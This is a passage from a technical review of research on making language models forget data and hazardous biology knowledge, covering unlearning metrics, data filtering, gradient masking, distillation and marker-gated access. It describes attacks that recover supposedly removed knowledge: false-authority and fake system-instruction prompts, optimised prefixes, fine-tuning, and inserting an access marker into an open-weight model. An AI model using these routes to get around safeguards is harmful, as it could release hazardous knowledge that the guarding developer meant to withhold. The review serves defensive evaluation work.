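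| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 | Not attacked |

The prompt-based methods do not seem to degrade as the forget set grows, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that they do. Forget Quality is a p-value, so the same gap gives a lower score when the test uses more questions. A 15-point gap gives about 0.77 with 40 questions but about 0.0002 with 400. If the test used every question, the published values imply that SPUL's gap from the reference was about 22 points with two authors in the forget set, 17 with ten and 14 with twenty, so the gap narrowed even though the score fell sharply. The weight-changing methods are still better, since NPO's gap with twenty authors was only about 4 points.

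This matters for the attacks, which covered only the two-author forget set. All six methods pass the 0.05 threshold on that set, but a high score means little with so few questions. Gupta and colleagues left out the prompt-based methods because they scored low on larger forget sets, although an operator of a hosted chatbot might well choose one for a few deletions.

*TOFU* (2024) offers some support for the metric. Pairs of reference models, each trained with a different number of authors left out, scored between 0.77 and 0.99, so models known to be alike get high values. But *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports values so low and so sensitive that methods were hard to compare.

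Other measures conflict with Forget Quality. On a membership inference score where zero is best, NPO got 29.4 and RMU got −29.9 after forgetting two authors. Model Utility can also overstate how well a model works for users, because it tests each question separately. When *BLUR* (2025) combined retained and forgotten questions in one prompt, the overlap between one method's answers and the correct answers to the retained questions fell from 0.586 to 0.384.

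### The attacks and the judge

For each of the 40 questions, a separate Llama model wrote eight kinds of adversarial prompt. Some claimed authority or imitated system instructions, while others used role-play, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice or an encyclopaedia entry to complete. A judge model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack, and the Llama model rewrote failed prompts and tried again.

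Attacks using false authority or fake system instructions succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time, and multiple-choice attacks 45% to 70%. The "direct" attack did little more than tell the model to answer from its training data, yet it succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so it is unclear how much the adversarial wording contributed. Forget Quality is based on the probabilities of prewritten answers, not the model's own replies, and Gupta and colleagues don't report how the judge scored replies to the plain English questions. Some of the difference between "forgotten" and "recovered" could therefore come from measuring them differently.

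The sample is also small. All 40 questions concern the same two people, and NPO's lead over SimNPO is six replies out of 320.

One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that invented an architect and a journalist as Al-Kuwaiti's parents. Three replies that repeated the reference answer word for word scored lower, between 0.412 and 0.646. Near the threshold, replies scoring 0.190 and 0.214 leaked something, while replies scoring 0.189 and 0.213 did not. No threshold would have classified more than eight of the ten correctly.

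Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies to cover a range of behaviour, so 70% is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy. They also found a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. But the false reply with the invented parents follows the sentence pattern of the true answer and contains 11 of its 14 words. ROUGE-L would make the same mistake as the judge, so the correlation is weak evidence that either detects leaked facts.

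### The missing control

To show that a reply came from leftover knowledge, researchers must know how often a model without that knowledge would give a similar reply. Gupta and colleagues don't report attacking such a model, although calculating Forget Quality requires one. Suitable models are also public, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses TOFU reference models that other researchers released.

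In the paper's main example, SimNPO had a Forget Quality of 0.999, but the model gave Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City when a prompt claimed an academic purpose. The control matters here because anyone could guess that from his surname. In the audit, one "clear leakage" was the statement that an author called Basil is male.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky success. If a wrong answer had a 20% chance of passing the judge, five independent attempts would produce at least one pass 67% of the time. A never-trained model should therefore be tested with the same prompts, judge and number of retries.

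If the attacks succeeded against that model 10% of the time, NPO would have left 81% of the gap in attack success rate between that model and the original: (72.8 − 10) / (87.5 − 10). If they succeeded 60% of the time, NPO would have left 47% of the gap.

Some of the leakage is real. One model's output stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and another model reproduced a long sentence about a second author's style word for word. A model that had never trained on the answers would be very unlikely to produce either. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can recover some supposedly forgotten facts, but not that they recover about three-quarters of them.

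### Seven other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They rejected one poor translation and asked each of the four models the other 279 without any adversarial wording. Of the 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L. German had the highest rate at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none.

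These figures can't be compared with the attack rates, because the prompts and the measure of leakage are different. They also lack a baseline from before unlearning. The three-billion-parameter model learned about the authors in English and might already have been unable to answer in Hindi. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with them.

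The four methods work differently, but their rates were identical in every language except French. That suggests the results depend more on the questions and scoring than on unlearning. The 2.95% means only that plain translated questions rarely produced text close to the reference answers.

### Attacks that may supply the answer

The attack follows the method in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), where the attacking model has access to the hidden answer while it writes prompts and so could include hints in them. The ten prompts that Gupta and colleagues print with their audit contain no such hints.

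Rybak and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had been made to forget twenty authors. Plain questions revealed up to 4.75% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method, and a search through as many as 4,220 prompts per question revealed between 8.25% and 60%. Their judge was stricter and did not count replies scoring around 0.80 as leaks. RMU had the second-lowest rate of seven methods, at 16.5%, but the highest in the UMass and Microsoft test, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about RMU depending on which test they chose.

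On 100 biology questions from WMDP, the search raised the success rate to as much as 93%. The attacking model was given the correct letter and the target model's probability for every option, so it could keep rewriting a question until the target chose that letter. This might also work on a model with no knowledge of biology.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many attacks inject the information they claim to find. One example is an optimised prefix of 100 tokens, which Łucki and colleagues used to raise an unlearned model's WMDP biology score to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prefix can hold around 1,500 bits:

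100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

The prefix could hold the answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 four-choice questions, which take about 1,430 bits to list, but this doesn't show that it did. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, and the search had no access to the answers to the rest.

In a second, more persuasive experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model heavily on the WMDP biology test, then used that model and seven questions to optimise a prefix. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the score of an ordinary copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried information about the answers or just made the model better at choosing answer letters. Either way, a higher score after an attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

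TOFU has a related weakness. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and the model improved on held-out questions. The biographies evidently share patterns, so a model can learn to guess answers. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) also warns that leaked information in GPT-4's text may make the reference model an imperfect standard.

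The answer format also affects the results. With an optimised prefix, one model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when it chose a letter and 26.3%, close to chance, when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar difference, particularly on NPO. This limits what can be concluded from the recoveries described earlier for RMU and NPO, which were measured with multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

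### Soft tokens that can produce anything

SPUL uses soft tokens to hide an answer, but someone with the model's weights can also optimise them to extract one. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) included the control that the UMass and Microsoft test lacks. They counted how many soft tokens it took to make a model produce a TOFU answer.

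For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 for the model trained on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning, and 3.07 for a model that had never trained on TOFU. The differences were not statistically significant. A single soft token could also make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400.

The attack needs the target text in advance and optimises the input until the model produces it, so we can't infer from its success what the model had learned. Without the never-trained model for comparison, the same numbers would have looked like proof that all seven methods had failed. Gupta and colleagues used much less powerful prompts, which consist of ordinary words and mostly repeat the question. With these prompts, guessing and errors in judging the answers are the greater concern.

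### TRIAGE: looking at the weights

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how the model changed internally. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, proposed a way to do this in September. For each weight, they estimate how strongly the model's error on a collection of texts responds to a small change in that weight:

F_i = average over the texts of (slope of the error with respect to weight i)²

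They calculate this before and after unlearning and express the difference as a percentage. They repeat it for the forget set, for related knowledge that the model should keep, and for general text.

RMU changed Llama 3.1 8B's response to hazardous WMDP text by 7.05%, to related text by 6.04% and to general text by 0.24%. DPO changed the response to related text more than to the target text, by 17.82% against 7.60%, even though accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. A developer could therefore use TRIAGE to detect possible damage to a related subject such as virology. Gradient ascent changed the response to general text most of all, which is a sign of a broken model that might otherwise appear to resist relearning.

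On TOFU, most methods produced almost no internal change. Ataee and Triantafillou consider this ambiguous. Removing facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning may require only a small change, but a failed method would look the same. They also state that a large change doesn't prove removal. Models that changed more on the forget set tended to recover more after relearning. TRIAGE can help testers decide which models to attack, but it can't replace the attacks.

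### The minimum test for a claim of removal

A developer who claims to have removed data from a model should compare three models: the original, the unlearned one and one that never trained on the forget set. The unlearned model should leak no more than the never-trained one, within a margin the developer sets in advance. A high p-value doesn't establish this, as the two-author results show. With success rates around 20%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 18 percentage points for 40 independent questions and about 6 for 400.

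| Attacker's access | Minimum test on all three models |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | The same plain and adversarial prompts, with the same number of attempts; written answers as well as multiple choice; other languages in which the original model can answer; human checks of a random sample of replies, without knowing which model wrote them |
| Fine-tuning | All of the above, repeated after identical fine-tuning on harmless text and on part of the forget set, with questions about facts left out of the fine-tuning |
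| Full weights | All of the above without any added prompts or filters, plus compression and changes to the activations; testers report the settings and computing they used |

The never-trained model must also be fine-tuned, because patterns in the data could improve its guesses. Soft-token attacks belong in the last row only if they are harder to carry out on the never-trained model than on the original.

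Passing would support a claim about only the attacks in the relevant row. For TOFU, creating the never-trained model takes one short round of fine-tuning. For hazardous biology, it requires training a language model from scratch on data without the hazardous material. A developer who hasn't done this can report only that particular attacks failed.

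## Deep Ignorance: keeping hazardous text out of training

Few developers can afford to train a second model without hazardous biology text just to check their unlearning. They could instead leave that text out of the training data for the model they release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, some with the hazardous text and some without it. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

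### A blocklist and a classifier

The main training set held about 410 million web documents, too many to run each one through a large model. The filter therefore started with a word search, which takes little compute, and used a classifier only on the documents that the search flagged.

For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in general biology papers. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every document that contained two or more of them, or 8.42% of the total. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

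In the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT scored each flagged document from 0 to 1. The filter removed any document that scored above about 0.01, a deliberately low threshold. A web page about a hospital's flu campaign, for example, might mention "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are both on the blocklist. The blocklist alone would discard that page, but the classifier could return it to the training data.

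Running both stages on all the data, including preparing the classifier, took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more science and more examples of following instructions. The "strong" filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, where it removed about half as many documents as the strong filter. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

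### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's biology questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions from one test. In another, they hid the list of options and compared the probability the model gave each answer on its own.

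| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the same test, so the filter had little knowledge to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training once a model could pass 50% on the full set of questions, and their models are weaker than other open models of similar size.

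The general scores hardly changed, but they don't show whether the model lost knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately and left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the hazardous questions. Since the blocklist contains terms such as "coronaviruses" and "virological surveillance", the strong filter probably reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, as RMU did.

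### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models that had been protected after training by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted for the full length of the attack, up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which was more than ten times what the circuit-breaking models withstood.

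Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is better evidence than a low test score that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because harmless text can restore only knowledge that is still in the weights, as happened when models unlearned with RMU were fine-tuned on such text.

Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap, but argue that good text may be hard to get, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, and its papers came from PubMed,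 a public database. The argument is stronger for dangerous information that is public but scattered, because an attacker needs expertise to recognise and collect it.

Other experiments found that filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text to undo document filtering as to undo RMU. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, and the same ratio was about seven. The experiments differ in subject, model size and filter, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to another model.

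O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then added the rewritten papers to the last part of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

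### Filtering words instead of documents

A news article about the war in Syria may contain one paragraph on a parasitic disease. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford's method labels individual tokens, so the model can still train on the rest of the article. One version ignores the model's errors on the medical tokens, and the other also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

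Short passages can matter. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

With the placeholder method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of general biology.

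The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After Rathi and Radford trained the models to do this, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, the token-filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer probably couldn't train them to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

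### Larger models

Shilov and colleagues worry that filtering will get harder as models grow. They cite the finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a larger model takes no more documents than poisoning a smaller one. If the same is true of learning hazardous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of a growing corpus will eventually let through enough documents for the model to learn it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the question as unresolved.

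Rathi and Radford found instead that filtering became more effective as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and others found the same in a 2026 experiment on language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids and can help biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They scored the models' predictions of mutation effects on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins and by 0.071 for models trained without them. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

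As the models got larger, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grew, but the filtered model also got better at viral proteins. Filtering can therefore be "more effective with scale" even when a large filtered model is more capable in this area than a small one. A developer worried about a particular level of danger should measure what the filtered model can do, not only how far it falls behind an unfiltered one.

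The average also hides large differences between viruses. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, the score for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral families restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. The protein sequences came from a public database, so the need for suitable data offers little protection here.

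### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A model can use hazardous text it has never trained on if someone puts that text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even then, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

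Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted this kind of failure. They work at Google DeepMind and use the term "ununlearning" for bringing back removed knowledge through the prompt. Their argument has three steps:

1. A capable model can learn a new concept from a description in its prompt.
2. It can do this if it knows the simpler ideas in the description.
3. Those simpler ideas are also needed for permitted tasks, so the developer can't remove them.

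Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of tigers but leaves its knowledge of cats and of the words "big" and "striped". If a prompt defines a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" too, but the model would then be worse at describing zebras. In the same way, a model that can help with school chemistry may be able to use a description that avoids the word "bomb" to work out how to make one.

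The definition of ununlearning includes knowledge that the model never learned, so the argument also applies to filtering training data. A perfect data filter produces the same model as perfect unlearning, and neither stops a user from supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies. Only the provider of a hosted model can enforce such filters.

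The argument is weaker when the attacker has to find the material first. If someone already has a paper on making a virus more transmissible, the model can only help them understand it. That help could matter a lot to a novice with ten difficult papers, but much less to a virologist. Search tools weaken this protection because the model can find the papers itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find them too. The argument hardly matters for personal data, which Shumailov and colleagues exclude, because an attacker who can type a customer's phone number into a prompt already has it.

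A model might also work out the missing knowledge without help from the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which language models combined scattered hints from their training data into general knowledge that no single document stated. Researchers don't know whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from filtered data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored near chance with the answer options hidden, so they apparently inferred little, but larger models that reason better could infer more.

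### Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text before training. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024, tolerates more mistakes in identifying that text. It keeps the hazardous text in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. REM, described earlier for corrupted images, uses a similar idea after training.

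Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of each layer, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. They then trained the model differently on three groups of articles:

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the training program switched off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
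- The remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The third group inevitably contains some biology that the labels missed. But once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a separate test, where they used the method to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of that amount. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

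On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same general performance, but made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Undoing it through fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for RMU, 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million for a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM therefore withstood fine-tuning no better than the stricter filter did. Its advantages over filtering are that it copes with bad labels and keeps more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

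The largest model in these experiments had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP score, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology made up 3.7% of the training tokens, probably a much larger share than weapons-related text would in a real corpus. The method might work less well with the fewer examples a real corpus would provide. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when an attacker supplies the missing information in a prompt.

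### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering and SGTM cannot help a developer who has already trained the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start from the trained model. They use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token.

In the first experiment by Lee and colleagues, the teacher had trained only on English. One student had previously trained on English and Korean, and another started with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But when the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean, the one that had previously trained on it recovered the language quickly, while the one that had started with random weights learned about as slowly as the teacher. Two models can therefore behave almost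 identically while one still holds the removed knowledge in its weights. A measure such as Forget Quality, which compares only outputs, could give both students the same score.

Developers usually don't have a teacher model trained without the hazardous material. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the knowledge in the original model with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a fresh one. The student copied the suppressed behaviour without inheriting the weights that held the knowledge. The developer needs to label only a small forget set and retain set, whereas filtering requires checking the whole corpus.

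Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of −0.30 give 0.182. A higher α makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest settings, the method produced models as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. These results come from small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division.

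The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. On Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a longer run.

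Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and applying unlearning before distillation would add little to the cost. The original model would still contain the hazardous knowledge, so the developer would have to delete it or keep its weights secure.

### What developers say they filter

By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, in documents such as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Google's technical report on Gemma 3. According to *Deep Ignorance*, none of them gave precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they tested the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters resemble the paper's or how much ordinary biology text they remove.

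The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate text to reduce memorisation, along with unnecessary personal data and "not safe for work" content. Beam's developer left filters for specific harms to future training runs. The report's description of the filtering already done gives no figures for how much text was removed or how this affected the model.

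Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues describe two open models. Evo 2 was trained on DNA without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open was trained on proteins without a large set of viral ones. In tests, ESM3-open's predictions were much worse for mutations in viral proteins but changed little for mutations in other proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but they couldn't measure how much ability the filter had removed because they had no unfiltered version for comparison.

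The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as reasons for caution about filtering. It adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Experiments on toxic text support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests and much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or obedience, which a model can show without special knowledge. If they are right, a filter for offensive content, such as Beam's, may do little to control how a model behaves.

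Developers could publish the effect of their filters without training a second full-sized model. They could train a small model with and without the filter, as Maiwald and colleagues did, and report both versions' scores on virology and hazardous biology. The gap between the scores would probably be larger at the released model's size, so the small models would underestimate both the protection and the damage from filtering.

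## Token Inoculation: keeping dual-use knowledge and controlling access to it

Filtering and unlearning tend to remove ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose that models keep dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains a model to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker and to refuse them otherwise. The provider can have its software insert the marker only for approved users, which makes it possible to control access with a single model.

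### Training with a marker

The marker is a new token with no meaning at first. Lee and colleagues add it to a model that already follows instructions, then train the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model trains on 5,000 biology papers from the WMDP forget set and 10,000 general documents. A program inserts the marker before each sentence it scores as hazardous, which is 40.5% of the sentences in the papers. The score depends on whether the sentence's embedding is closer to those of sentences with laboratory terms, such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", or to those with clinical terms, such as "patient" and "outbreak". This is a crude measure of danger. For example, the program marks an ordinary immunology sentence in a paper on the Epstein–Barr virus, which lists the immune cells that control the infection.

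The second stage fine-tunes the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on the hazardous papers, with the marker placed just before each correct answer. The data also repeats 500 of these questions without the marker, each followed by a refusal, and includes about 7,000 ordinary examples.

Token Inoculation builds on inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model to misbehave under an explicit instruction. The model learns to associate the misbehaviour with the instruction and tends not to misbehave without it.

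### Safety and usefulness

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the experiments. General knowledge is the average score on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | General knowledge (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | – |
| Token Inoculation, no marker | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.688 |
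| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 | 0.508 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.421 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of hazardous accuracy removed and the fraction of virology accuracy kept. Token Inoculation removed 77% of the hazardous accuracy and kept 90% of the virology accuracy. RMU's score implies that it kept only about two-thirds of the virology accuracy. Token Inoculation's advantage over refusal training is less certain, because refusal training's results varied widely between runs and another part of the paper gives its score as 0.642.

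Token Inoculation had the highest combined score on all five models tested. The paper's abstract reports hazardous accuracy "near 18%", but this is true of only two models, and the other three scored between 22% and 30%. Two of the five kept only about 78% of their general knowledge.

When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, the Token Inoculation model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. The RMU model refused almost none and gave wrong answers to 91.2%. A wrong answer can still contain useful details, so three AI judges looked for procedures, quantities and similar information. At least one judge found some in 13.8% of the RMU model's replies and 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's. On the 142 most dangerous questions, the figures were 38.7% and 8.5%. A model given refusal training did better, at 2.8%, but it refused 48.2% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 30.1%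 for the Token Inoculation model.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answer it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing virology questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. The filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained could refuse medical questions without knowing the answers, but were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine. Knowledge may therefore matter most when permitted and forbidden questions are very similar.

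### What happens when someone else has the marker

The model scored 80.4% on WMDP biology, slightly above the original, when its reply began with the marker. Typing the marker into a question didn't help the user, since the model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions with it and 86.3% without it. Llama 3.1 8B reacted much more strongly, refusing 99.2% of general-knowledge questions that contained the marker. An attacker who hid the marker in a web page could perhaps stop such a model from answering questions about the page.

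Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the marker out of anything a user can send. A provider that lets customers write the opening words of a reply would have to filter those too. Lee and colleagues also warn that preserving hazardous knowledge is risky if someone gets around the marker, and they treat the method as one layer of protection among several. The line between hazardous and harmless differs between deployments, and moving it currently requires marking the text and training the model again.

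The method assumes that the provider keeps the weights secret. Anyone who runs a copy of the model controls the whole input, including the start of the reply, so they can insert the marker and get the hazardous answers. This is even easier than undoing RMU, which took ten training examples. The provider could publish the model without the marker in its vocabulary, but the numbers that represent the marker would still be in the weights, and an attacker could feed them in directly. If the provider deleted those numbers too, the hazardous knowledge would remain, and fine-tuning could probably bring it out, as it did after refusal training in tests by Łucki and colleagues.

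### One question from two people

A vaccine researcher might ask which changes to a virus would let it escape the antibodies that the current vaccine triggers, in order to update the vaccine. A weapon maker might ask the same question to create a strain that the vaccine won't stop.

| Approach | Vaccine researcher | Weapon maker |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Gets no useful answer unless she supplies the relevant papers | Gets no useful answer unless he supplies the papers or retrains the model |
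| Refusal | Gets a refusal if the model treats the question as hazardous | Gets the same response as the researcher |
| Access gating | Gets an answer once the provider has approved her | Gets a refusal unless he obtains an approved account or the weights |

If a researcher and a weapon maker type the same words, no method that relies on the text alone can treat them differently. A more precise refusal policy helps only when the wording reveals the purpose, and the weapon maker can copy the researcher's wording. Access gating uses information from outside the conversation, such as where someone works. The provider then has to detect false credentials and stolen accounts, and keep sensitive records of who has access. A legitimate researcher at a little-known laboratory may also struggle to get approval.

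Without gating, a model that refuses more hazardous questions also refuses more ordinary ones. If a model received 1,000 ordinary virology questions and 100 hazardous ones, then at the rates Lee and colleagues measured for written answers, a model with refusal training would refuse 482 of the ordinary questions and fail to refuse about 5 of the hazardous ones. A model with Token Inoculation would refuse 301 and fail to refuse about 12. Refusal training would therefore block about seven more hazardous questions than Token Inoculation, but also 181 more ordinary ones.

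That drawback is acceptable if a single answer could help start a pandemic, but not if the worst outcome is a stolen password. Gating makes strict defaults easier to justify, because people with a good reason to ask can get an answer another way. For the most dangerous biology, a provider should go further and use two models, as Li and colleagues suggest, with the knowledge removed from the general one. Someone who stole the general model's weights would then not get that knowledge. Few people need it for their work, so the second model would inconvenience fewer users than in a field like cybersecurity.

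### Restricted cybersecurity models

OpenAI already restricts access to some cybersecurity capabilities. Its general model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses some cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations of jailbreaks, which try to get around refusals, using fixed prompts and using several turns of conversation. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme can use more specialised models. In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers and gave the higher one a more advanced cybersecurity model, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

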